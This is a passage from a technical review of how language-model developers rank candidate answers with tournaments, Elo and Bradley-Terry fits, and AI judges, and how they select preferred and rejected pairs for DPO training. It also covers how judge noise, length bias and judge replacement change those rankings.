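Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination nearly matches the round-robin with far fewer comparisons, and they use it in the rest of their experiments. Their results are consistent with this conclusion but too imprecise to establish it. With 250 test requests, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so neighbouring results in the table are too close to distinguish. Even the 5-point gap between the anchor and the round-robin is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference.

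All five formats clearly improved on the starting win rate of 16.4%. Reinforcement learning with pointwise scores from the same judge did not change the win rate, but this comparison is confounded because the judge saw only the final answers when it gave pointwise scores.

Most of the variation between formats comes from one kind of request. The test set has five tasks with 50 requests each. On searches for nearby places, the win rate was 41.3% with the anchor, 43.0% with Swiss, 66.3% with the round-robin and 69.9% with seeded single elimination. Averaged over the other four tasks, the win rates were 24.4%, 24.6%, 24.5% and 23.2%, in the same order. The paper reports only one result for each format, so the gap of more than 20 points on nearby-place searches could be due to chance in a training run. With 50 requests, a gap that large is probably not due only to the choice of test requests.

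The number of attempts per request seems to matter more than the tournament format. With seeded single elimination, the win rate rose from 20.8% with two attempts to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. A round-robin among eight attempts reached 32.9% and takes 28 comparisons, about as many as the 30 in seeded single elimination among sixteen. If judging is the main expense, a larger pool with a sparser tournament looks like the better use of the budget, though the model then has to write twice as many attempts.

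### When only the top places count

The tournament format makes little difference to which answer wins. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used tournaments to pick the best of eight answers. Five AI verifiers voted on each match, each judging a different aspect, such as logical soundness. One test had 300 problems that asked for a legal chess move. With answers from GPT-5.2, single elimination picked a correct one on 70.0% of problems, Swiss on 70.3% and double elimination on 72.3%, each with a standard error of about 2.6 points. In a second test, on finding strong moves, single elimination was the best of the three formats for GPT-5.2 and the worst for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

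The draw didn't matter much either. Guan and Du redrew the bracket at random five times, and accuracy on the legal-move problems stayed between 68.7% and 71.3%. They explain that most problems have several correct candidates, so if a bad draw eliminates one, others remain. This is a good reason to trust a knockout to find a correct answer, but it doesn't make the order of the losers any more reliable.

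*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) compared three tournament formats on the top three places as well as the winner. The candidates were ten small programs, each defining the reward for training an agent in a simulated environment. A vision-language model judged them from images of what the trained agents did. The team froze the agents at two points in training and had the model judge the same images in each format: a round-robin, a five-round Swiss tournament, and king of the hill, which plays candidates one after another in random order until one is left.

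| Format | Matches, both points | Cost, both points | Top three at the later point |
|---|---|---|---|
| King of the hill | 18 | $2.97 | 5, 8, 7 |
| Swiss | 49 | $8.48 | 8, 5, 1 |
| Round-robin | 90 | $15.40 | 8, 5, 1 |

The numbers in the last column identify the programs. At the later point, Swiss and the round-robin produced the same top three in the same order. At the earlier point, they produced the same winner and had two of the top three in common, but every agent was still failing the task, so there was little difference between them to rank.

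The agreement at the later point is weaker evidence than it looks. Programs 5 and 8 had produced agents that succeeded in all three test episodes, while no other agent succeeded more than once, so the top two were easy to identify. In a separate experiment, the team ran the Swiss tournament three times on the same agents with GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. Programs 8 and 5 came first and second every time, but third place went to program 3 twice and program 10 once, and never to program 1. Swiss and the round-robin may therefore have agreed on third place by luck.

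A tournament format that is cheap per round can cost more overall if it needs more rounds. When Triantafyllidis and colleagues used each format to guide the rest of the training, king of the hill needed six rounds of assessment, compared with two for Swiss. It cost more in total and produced a weaker agent.

### Letting ratings choose the pairs

Swiss pairing uses the results so far to decide which candidates meet next. Elo ratings can also guide pairing, since they change after every comparison. This helps because a match between two closely rated candidates reveals more about their order than one with an almost certain result, but ratings based on very few matches are mostly noise.

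Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) faced this problem when ranking prompts in *PrefPO*. Their method improves a prompt by keeping a pool of versions. At each step, a judge compares the outputs of two versions, another call to an AI model rewrites the losing version, and the rewrite joins the pool. They either picked the two versions at random or used the two with the highest Elo ratings.

On 148 difficult instruction-following tasks, random draws led to a prompt that passed all 20 test runs on 82.4% of tasks, compared with 81.1% for Elo-guided selection. The margin of error on each figure is about 6 points. Singhal and colleagues suggest that updating a rating after a single vote gives too little signal. A run makes 15 comparisons while the pool grows from two versions to 17, so the average version takes part in fewer than two, which supports their explanation. Ratings of candidates for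 a training pair would have much the same problem unless the judge compared the candidates many times.

Ratings are more useful when the competitors stay the same over a long series of matches. In *ELO-EVOLVE*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding it whenever a judge preferred its answer to another model's. They chose each opponent from a pool of three, using Elo ratings to favour models close to the trained model's current strength. After 500 steps, its win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.2%, the same as when it trained against only the best of the three opponents. Training against only one of the other two gave 48.2% and 46.5%. Using ratings therefore removed the need to know in advance which opponent would work best.

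### Choosing pairs for the model they will train

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) ask which comparisons would most improve the model after DPO, since an accurate ranking is only a means to a better model. Human labels often cost much more than extra outputs, so a developer with a fixed labelling budget can generate many candidates for each prompt and pay for verdicts on only a few of the possible pairs. Each labelled pair is used directly for training, without first building a ranking.

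A plan $D$ sets the share of the budget that goes to each possible pair. Han and colleagues choose the plan that minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(I(\theta^\star)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^\star)\right),\qquad \Sigma_D(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\left[g(e;\theta)\,g(e;\theta)^\top\right]$$

Here $\theta^\star$ denotes the parameters of the best achievable model, and $e$ is a pair of outputs to the same prompt. The vector $g(e;\theta)$ gives each parameter's effect on how strongly the model favours one output over the other. Averaging over the plan gives $\Sigma_D$, which measures how much information the labels provide about each direction in parameter space. The matrix $I$ measures how much the model's outputs change in each of those directions. The dagger denotes a form of matrix inverse, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is the uncertainty that remains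 after labelling, weighted by how much it affects the model's outputs.

Suppose a model has two parameters, errors in the first matter four times as much as errors in the second, and each pair is informative about only one of them. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to pairs about the first parameter, the criterion becomes $4/q+1/(1-q)$. An even split gives 10. The best split puts two thirds of the labels on the first parameter and gives 9. Labeling only pairs about the first parameter would be a mistake, because the model would learn nothing about the second.

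Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable one is very likely at most a constant times this criterion divided by the number of labels. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a different constant, on the average shortfall of any training method. In the example, moving from the even split to the best one lowers the upper bound as much as collecting 11% more labels.

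Nobody knows the best parameters before training, so the practical version of the method uses the reference model's parameters instead. The paper shows that the resulting plan is close to optimal if the two sets of parameters are close. A developer can compute the plan before collecting any verdicts and send all the pairs to annotators in one batch, which isn't possible with a knockout or a Swiss tournament. The criterion has no term for how close the two outputs are in quality, so it won't direct comparisons away from pairs that a judge finds hard to tell apart.

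In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 candidates each, the method's shortfall was 4 to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier method that selects comparisons to learn an accurate ranking. It was 58 to 61% smaller than that of ActiveDPO, which selects them with an estimated reward model and which the team restricted to a single batch. Other simulations tested a simple rule that favours the outputs the reference model is most likely to generate. That rule did poorly, worse than choosing pairs uniformly at random. But these simulations satisfy the theory's assumptions, which real language models meet only approximately.

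The experiments with language models were small. In one, GPT-2 Large wrote eight film reviews for each of 175 prompts, and the method chose one pair per prompt for labelling. Training on these pairs gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment, which served as the reward, and drift from the reference model than training on arbitrary pairs.

In the other experiment, the method selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. The model won more often after training on the selected pairs than after training on an arbitrary set of the same size. This experiment tests which pairs to keep, while the film-review experiment tests which candidates to compare. Neither included a tournament, so the method has not been measured against the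 formats above.

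## Choosing the preferred and the dispreferred output

After a prompt's candidates are ranked, the developer has to choose which of them to train on. Suppose a judge scores four answers 9, 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. These answers form six possible pairs, and selection rules vary from keeping one pair to keeping all six.

### The selection rules

Pairing the best answer with the worst keeps only the 9 and the 3. This pair's label is the least likely to be wrong, and the model learns to avoid whatever made the worst answer bad. Without the 8 and the 6, though, the model isn't trained on what separates an excellent answer from a good one. LLM-jp-4 follows this rule. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Qwen2, a family of open models from Alibaba, followed it too.

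Pairing the best answer with a random lower-ranked one, as in Tülu 3, shows the model both subtle and obvious faults. It also produces more wrong labels, because some pairs have scores as close as 9 and 8.

Keeping all six pairs uses the full ranking of the four answers. The middle answers then appear as both chosen and rejected outputs. The 8 is chosen in two pairs and rejected in one, while the 6 is chosen in one and rejected in two. DPO weights every pair equally at the start of training, so these roles partly cancel, and the initial push on each answer is proportional to its wins minus its losses, or +3, +1, −1 and −3 from the highest score to the lowest. One badly misjudged answer can make three pairs wrong instead of one.

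A minimum margin drops pairs whose scores are too close. A margin of 2, for example, drops only the pair of 9 and 8. Developers can add a margin to any of the other rules. If they add it to the best-against-worst rule, it removes whole prompts where all the candidates are about equally good or equally bad.

Measuring the margin between two candidates requires scores, or at least repeated comparisons, because win counts from a single round-robin with consistent verdicts only rank the candidates.

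### How selection exaggerates differences

A high score can come from a good answer or from a lucky error by the judge, and the top-scoring candidate has probably had some of both. Suppose each score $S$ is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of an answer with score $S$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S]=\mu+\lambda(S-\mu),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

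where $\mu$ is the average quality, $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance of quality among the candidates and $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the judge's errors. If the two variances are equal, $\lambda$ is one half. An answer that scores two points above average is then only one point better than average, and half of the six-point gap between the 9 and the 3 is noise.

This shrinkage affects all the selection rules, but they differ in how often it results in the worse answer being marked as better. The table shows the expected results for four candidates when quality and error have equal variance, with gaps in standard deviations of the judge's scores.

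| Rule | Pairs per prompt | Average gap in score | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 2.1 | 89% |
| Best against a random lower-ranked answer | 1 | 1.4 | 79% |
| All pairs | 6 | 1.1 | 75% |
| All pairs at least one standard deviation apart | 2.9 | 1.8 | 88% |

Pairing answers whose scores differ by at least one standard deviation yields almost three times as many pairs as pairing only the best answer with the worst, with nearly the same accuracy. But the extra pairs reuse the same few answers, so they carry less new information than pairs from new prompts would.

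Judging each answer several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. With 11 independent judgments per answer, the error variance falls to an eleventh and $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 0.92. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time, so if the judge always favours long answers, the longest one will still score too high.

### Margins, length and ties

For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues required a gap of at least 2 points between the best and worst answers on their ten-point helpfulness scale, and at least 1 point on the five-point scale they used for safety prompts. When several answers tied for the lowest score, they kept up to two of them as rejected outputs. They also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to make the model less likely to learn a preference for length.

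Such filters also change the mix of prompts. In the data for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, one source of math problems supplied 5,000 pairs when the model reasoned briefly but only 874 when it reasoned at length. Longer reasoning probably left fewer wrong answers to reject, though the team also removed very long outputs.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when close pairs stay in the data. In their translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a human translation. The highest and lowest scorers formed a clear pair. The two translations closest in score formed a tied pair, with the marginally higher one as the chosen output. Adding the tied pairs to the clear ones lowered translation quality at almost every distance from the reference model. The team also trained a summarization model without the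 closest pair for each prompt, and the summaries got worse when they added those pairs back.

The tied pairs also held the trained model closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues explain this with a formula for the model that DPO would ideally produce:

$$\frac{\pi^\star(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^\star(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

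Here $\gamma$ is the true probability that a judge prefers the chosen output. If judges would split 70–30 in favor of the chosen output and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ratio of its probability to the rejected output's should become about 5.4 times as large. If they would split evenly, the last factor is 1 and the ratio should stay the same. Plain DPO can't distinguish these two cases from one verdict per pair.

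The team therefore built two versions of DPO that accept ties as a separate label. One uses Davidson's model of ties, and the other uses Rao and Kupper's, in which a judge names a winner only when the difference between the outputs exceeds a threshold. In both versions, the loss on a tied pair is lowest when the model favours neither output more than the reference model does. Adding ties labelled this way no longer hurt performance. A developer using ordinary DPO is better off discarding tied pairs.

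A filter can also work without the judge's scores. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) kept only pairs whose two outputs had very different probabilities under the reference model, after adjusting for length. It didn't matter which output was more probable. These pairs also tended to have larger gaps between their GPT-4 scores. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of 10, a Llama 3 model reached 7.80 with 31% of the data and 7.40 with all of it. Mistral 7B did best with 70% of the data, scoring 7.13 compared with 6.96 for all of it, and stricter filtering gave almost no gain. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 80 questions.

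Huang and Goyal recommend nearly the opposite. Their measure, DCRM, divides the margin in reward by the total difference between the two outputs, which includes the gap in their probabilities:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_c-r_r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

DCRM's numerator grows with the reward model's margin. In the denominator, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one output into the other, and $p$ is the gap in their log-probabilities under the reference model. Across the datasets tested, DCRM correlated more strongly with gains on AlpacaEval (0.59) than the margin alone did (0.43). Larger probability gaps were associated with smaller gains. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM, instead of the best and worst answers, reduced the margin somewhat but made the texts more similar, and the reported results were better in every setting.

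Length may partly explain the conflict over probability gaps. Huang and Goyal sum log-probabilities over the whole output, so a long answer and a short one usually get very different totals, while Diwan and colleagues divide by length before comparing. Many of Huang and Goyal's datasets also paired answers from different models, and a large gap between such answers often reflects style.

Elaborate selection may not be worth the extra time when the model keeps generating fresh answers during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen for labelling by a two-step rule. The rule picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model separated most widely relative to its reference model. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the rule gave no consistent gain in win rate,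 and each update took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, that model's accuracy on general benchmarks stayed level when it was trained on selected pairs but fell by almost 10 points on average when it was trained on random pairs, with large differences between runs.

### Meta-Rewarding: Elo scores for judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* chooses training pairs directly from fitted Elo scores, but the scores rank the model's judgments rather than its answers. A single model, initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes answers, judges them, and then compares its own judgments as a meta-judge. DPO trains it on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments, and the improved model produces the data for the next round.

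In each round, the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every answer 11 times, scoring it out of 5 each time. It then ranks the answers by mean score. An earlier version of the method paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which made answers longer from round to round because the judge tended to score longer answers higher. The new rule treats all scores near the top as equivalent and takes the shortest of those answers as the chosen output. It takes the longest of the answers near the bottom as the rejected output.

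A parameter, $\rho$, sets how much of the score range counts as near the top or bottom. If the mean scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4, the chosen output is the shortest one scoring at least 4.2 and the rejected output is the longest one scoring at most 4.0. To counteract the bias towards length, the rule can therefore reduce the margin between the two outputs, in this case from 1.0 to as little as 0.2.

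The judgments go through a longer procedure:

1. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge was least certain about it.
2. The meta-judge compares every pair of judgments of that answer in both orders. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, so this takes up to 110 comparisons.
3. A weighting offsets position bias. If the judgment shown first wins 60% of the time, a win from first position counts as 0.4 and a win from second position counts as 0.6.
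4. A Bradley-Terry fit to the weighted wins gives each judgment a score, which the paper calls an Elo score.
5. The judgment with the highest score becomes the chosen output and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected output. A random draw breaks ties.
6. A final filter removes pairs whose chosen judgment is too long, since the meta-judge favours length too.

The weighting has less effect than it seems to. A judgment that beats another in both orders earns 0.4 for winning when shown first and 0.6 for winning when shown second, the same total as with equal weights of 0.5. If whichever judgment is shown first wins both times, each earns 0.4 instead of 0.5. The weights can matter more only when there are ties or unreadable verdicts. Because every judgment is compared with every other, counting wins would usually pick the same highest and lowest judgments.

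Over four rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same training with the length rule but without the meta-judge raised it to 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The evidence that the meta-judge caused the difference is mixed. Its judgment pairs were used in training only in the first two rounds, yet the lead on AlpacaEval grew from 0.6 points after the third round to 4 after the fourth. The two final models also used different length settings, with $\rho$ set to 0.4 for the model trained with the meta-judge and 0.1 for the one trained without it. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 without the meta-judge gave 35.8% on AlpacaEval, so the setting alone probably doesn't explain the lead. As a judge, the final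 model trained with the meta-judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 pairs, compared with 53.0% for the one trained without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The meta-judge became more biased between the first and second rounds. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, the rate at which it chose the one shown first rose from 48% to 88%. By then the Elo fit was mostly ranking judgments by how high a score they gave. Training on these pairs raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

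The length rule mainly made answers shorter. Without the meta-judge, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 in the fourth round cut the average answer from 2,063 characters to 1,806. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 34.7% to 35.8%, and the ordinary win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%.

### Training pairs from battles between models

Answers from competing models can also supply training pairs. *Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) simulated a chatbot arena in which a 7-billion-parameter model, WizardLM-β, competed with three others. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the answers two at a time, in both orders, and scored each from 1 to 10. For DPO, the winning answer became the chosen output and the losing answer the rejected one. Luo and colleagues used Elo ratings only to rank whole models on a separate test set, not to select training pairs.

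The team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least a set threshold. They tried thresholds from 0 to 5, and 2 worked best for DPO. It cut the data by 40%, from about 30,000 pairs to 18,100, and slightly raised the trained model's Elo rating, from 1165 to 1187, which corresponds to a 53% chance of beating the model trained on all the pairs. For a model trained only to imitate the winning answers, the best threshold was 3.

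Llama-3-70B-Instruct also assigned these test ratings, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce what that judge rates highly. That can't fully explain the model's progress over three rounds of training, because its Arena-Hard score, which comes from a GPT-4 judge, rose from 5.2 to 31.5. But those rounds combined imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the increase can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

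### When the worst output is too bad

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that pairing the best answer with the worst does not keep improving results as the number of candidates grows. They trained four models, versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on pairs drawn from 5 to 200 of each model's own answers per prompt, which a reward model scored. As the number of answers grew, results for one model fluctuated without improving, and results for the other three eventually declined.

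For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team used up to 400 answers. The table lists the model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 next to the gaps the normal model predicts when half of the variance is noise. The gaps are again in standard deviations of the judge's scores.

| Answers per prompt | Expected gap in score | Expected gap in quality | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 45.2% |
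| 20 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 42.0% |

Noise exaggerates the gap in every row, but it can't explain the decline. If noise were the only problem, adding answers would always help, because the real difference in quality keeps growing and the share of correct labels rises from about 92% with five answers to almost 100% with 400.

To find the best pairs, Xiao and colleagues marked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of the mean. They took the answer nearest each point and trained separate models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 in all. In most cases the best pairing was an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct this gave 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual method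 of pairing the best and worst of five answers, and 5 points more than pairing the best and worst of 200.

The new rule's 3-point advantage is uncertain, because two teams' results for choosing the best and worst of five outputs differ by as much. Xiao and colleagues quote the earlier of these results, 48.2%, which Meng, Xia and Chen obtained on the same model. The penalty for extreme rejected outputs is better established, because the differences are larger and come from one set of experiments.

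With 400 answers per prompt and the best one as the chosen output, rejecting the worst answer gave a win rate of 42.0%. Rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean raised it to 49.1%, compared with 48.3% for an answer one standard deviation below and 48.2% for an average answer. The last three results are too close to separate on a benchmark of 805 prompts, so the exact position seems to matter little across this range. Closer pairs did badly, with a win rate of 28.4% when the rejected answer was two standard deviations above the mean.

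The problem lies at the bottom of the ranking. When the worst answer was the rejected output, moving the chosen output from the top scorer down to two standard deviations above the mean lowered the win rate from 42.0% to 39.4%. If the reward model occasionally gave a poor answer a much too high score, that answer would often rank first in a pool of 400, and avoiding the top scorer would have helped.

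Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The loss fell lower on best-against-worst pairs than on any other pairing they tracked, yet the resulting models did worse. They argue that a very wide reward gap saturates the loss, so the pair stops providing a useful signal and the model fits peculiarities of the outliers. However, their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but that loss contains the trained model's own likelihood ratios. Those ratios start equal however far apart the scores are, so a wide score gap does not saturate the loss at the start. A modified explanation still fits the loss curves, in which the model quickly learns to tell an excellent answer from a terrible one and then gets little further signal from the pair.

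Experiments on code give some idea of what makes a rejected output useful. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same correct GPT-4o programs as the chosen outputs throughout and varied only the source of the rejected ones. Every rejected program failed at least one test, so no judge's errors were involved. Rejected outputs made of gibberish of the same length helped little more than further training on the chosen programs alone. Wrong programs written for other prompts worked better than gibberish, even with their tokens shuffled. A rejected output apparently has to resemble an attempt at the task, which the worst of 400 answers may not do.

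The dispreferred output can also be too close to a correct answer. Cai and colleagues found that using wrong programs from smaller models as the rejected outputs produced better students than using the student's own wrong programs, in all 18 combinations they tried. For a student with 14 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when rejected programs from a 1-billion-parameter model replaced the student's own. They suggest that the student's mistakes often share most of their features with a correct program and so offer less contrast.

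Xiao and colleagues recommend generating many answers, choosing the best and rejecting the worst of five picked at random. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 below. That is still within the range where their results were good. The worst of four candidates averages about 1.0 below the mean and the worst of eight about 1.4, so pipelines of ordinary size can pair the best answer with the worst without reaching the range where results decline.

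## How the ranking changes when the judge changes, and why

Changing the judge that ranks a prompt's candidates can have four effects, often several at once. All the scores can shift up or down by the same amount. The verdicts can become noisier. The new judge can favour outputs with a particular feature, such as greater length. It can value different qualities, which reverses the order of some outputs. A uniform shift doesn't change which of two outputs ranks higher, but any of the other three effects can change which output a developer marks as chosen or rejected.

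### The four effects

The Bradley-Terry model can represent all four effects if each judge $k$ has its own settings:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j)=\sigma\big(d_k(s_{ik}-s_{jk})+b_k(x_i-x_j)\big)$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is candidate $i$'s latent score by judge $k$'s standards. The judge's discrimination $d_k$ is how reliably its verdicts follow a difference in those scores. The number $x_i$ describes a feature of the output, such as its length, and $b_k$ is how much the judge favours that feature. The earlier example had fitted scores of 0.74 for answer A, −0.15 for B and −0.59 for C.

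If a judge shifts every score by the same amount, the differences between scores stay the same. For example, if one judge scores four answers 9, 8, 6 and 3 and a stricter one scores them 8, 7, 5 and 2, rules based on rank or margin select the same pairs. The shift matters only for rules with a fixed cut-off. LLM-jp-4's filter drops most prompts whose best answer scores 6 or lower, so it could discard a prompt because the stricter judge gave the best answer a 6 instead of a 7.

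Noise doesn't change the latent scores, but it makes each verdict less reliable. Halving $d_k$ lowers A's chance of beating C from 79% to 66%, so if the judge compares the two answers only once, the risk of a reversed label rises from 21% to 34%.

Suppose the new judge favours long answers, and B is long enough to gain 1 point on the latent scale. B then leads A by 0.11 and becomes the output most likely to be chosen. The order can also reverse without this bonus if the judges have different standards. For example, one may care most about completeness and the other about clarity. We can't tell these two effects apart using the verdicts alone. A preference for long answers is a bias if the developer considers length irrelevant, but a reasonable standard if the developer wants detail.

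Suppose a second judge compares A, B and C, again ten times per pair. It prefers B to A 6–4, B to C 7–3 and A to C 6–4.

| Candidate | Wins in 20: first judge | Wins in 20: second judge | Elo scale: first judge | Elo scale: second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 10 | 1629 | 1500 |
| B | 9 | 13 | 1474 | 1572 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 1397 | 1428 |

If the developer pairs the best answer with the worst, switching judges changes the chosen answer from A to B, while C is still rejected. Both judges prefer A to C, so the second judge would agree with the first judge's pair, but that pair trains the model towards A instead of B. If the developer keeps all three pairs, only the label on A and B reverses.

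These verdicts don't show which effect caused the change, and it may have been noise. If a single judge prefers A to B 55% of the time, two separate runs of ten comparisons will differ by three or more wins about a quarter of the time. The two judges here differ by three. To tell a real difference from noise, the developer has to run the same judge twice and see how much its verdicts change.

### Replacing a judge with a newer version

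*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares old and new versions of three open models as judges. Both versions of each model scored the same machine-learning research proposals one at a time, 220 for Qwen and Gemma and 300 for Mistral. The table gives the average score shift in standard deviations and Kendall's tau between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. It also gives the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed, and how far that share exceeds the share that changed between two runs of the same version.

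| New version | Average shift | Kendall's tau | Top 30% replaced | Excess over a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

The change in a judge's average score is a poor guide to how much its ranking changed. Gemma's average hardly moved, yet its ranking changed far more than a rerun would explain. The new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. That pattern alone would widen the gaps between proposals without changing their order, but a tau of 0.51 means many pairs also switched order.

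Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so choosing the top 30% mostly means choosing among ties. A random choice would replace 70% of the selection. If a judge scored training data this way, and the scores of a prompt's candidates were independent, all four candidates would tie on about three quarters of prompts. The new version could still find faults, but it failed to reflect them in its scores. It wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones.

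Zhang and Yang also tested a commercial upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, in which a shift in scores accounted for more of the change. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions placed 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off. Adjusting the scores for the shift reduced that disagreement to 19%. No such adjustment can correct a changed order, because two proposals with the same old score may need different new ones.

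A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of labelled judgments. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, accuracy rose from 46% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 62% with the 4-billion-parameter one. That step was also clearly significant on votes from Chatbot Arena. After correction for the number of tests, no other step between neighbouring models, including every MiniMax upgrade, was significant on any dataset. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model scored 77% and the smallest 78%.

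### Leaderboards under different judges

Most other evidence on changing judges comes from ranking whole models. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the same questions and then scored all the answers, including their own. The average MT-Bench scores, out of 10, are shown below with one column per judge.

| Model scored | Qwen | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude | Average |
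|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

Llama ranks Claude first, GPT ranks itself first, and the other three judges rank Gemini first, though one of them, Qwen, ranks itself equal first. The disagreement is small. Four of the five judges put the same three models at the top, Llama fourth and Qwen last, and the top two differ by only 0.03 points on average.

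The table also shows several of the effects described above. Gemini scored the strongest models more than a point higher than GPT did. Claude's scores for the five models span 2.7 points, while Qwen's span only 0.15, less than their margin of error. Qwen's shared first place in its own ranking may therefore reflect a failure to distinguish between the models as much as a bias toward its own answers. GPT seems more biased toward its own answers. It scored them 0.47 points above Gemini's, while the Llama, Claude and Qwen judges scored them 0.11 to 0.19 points below Gemini's.

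On MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated mental health support sessions, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. Only Qwen's ranking differed, and it still placed Qwen last, as the other judges did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that specialised scoring criteria leave less room for preferences about style. Claude also led by half a point on a five-point scale, so small differences between the judges were less likely to change the winner.

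The team measured how often a randomly chosen judge picked a different winner from the full panel. This happened in 51% of trials on MT-Bench and 20% on MindEval. The MindEval rate is what would result if one judge in five disagreed with the panel.

AI judges did much worse at reproducing human rankings of creative work. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 people who work in advertising and marketing. Each comparison showed two anonymous answers to a brief for a brand, drawn from 16 models. Three AI judges then compared the same pairs in both orders, under three sets of instructions. The researchers ranked the models separately for three kinds of brief, which gave 27 correlations between an AI judge's ranking and the human one. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33.

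Part of this disagreement comes from how similar the models were. According to the fitted scores, people would prefer the best model to the worst only 61% of the time. If the briefs were evenly divided, each model had about 460 human comparisons per kind of brief, so its win rate has a standard error of more than 2 points. The win rates span only about 11 points overall, so even a judge with the same taste as the professionals would not have reliably reproduced the order of the middle models. The low correlations still show that these judges couldn't replace the human panel, but they don't show that the judges would disagree with the panel as much about models that differ more.

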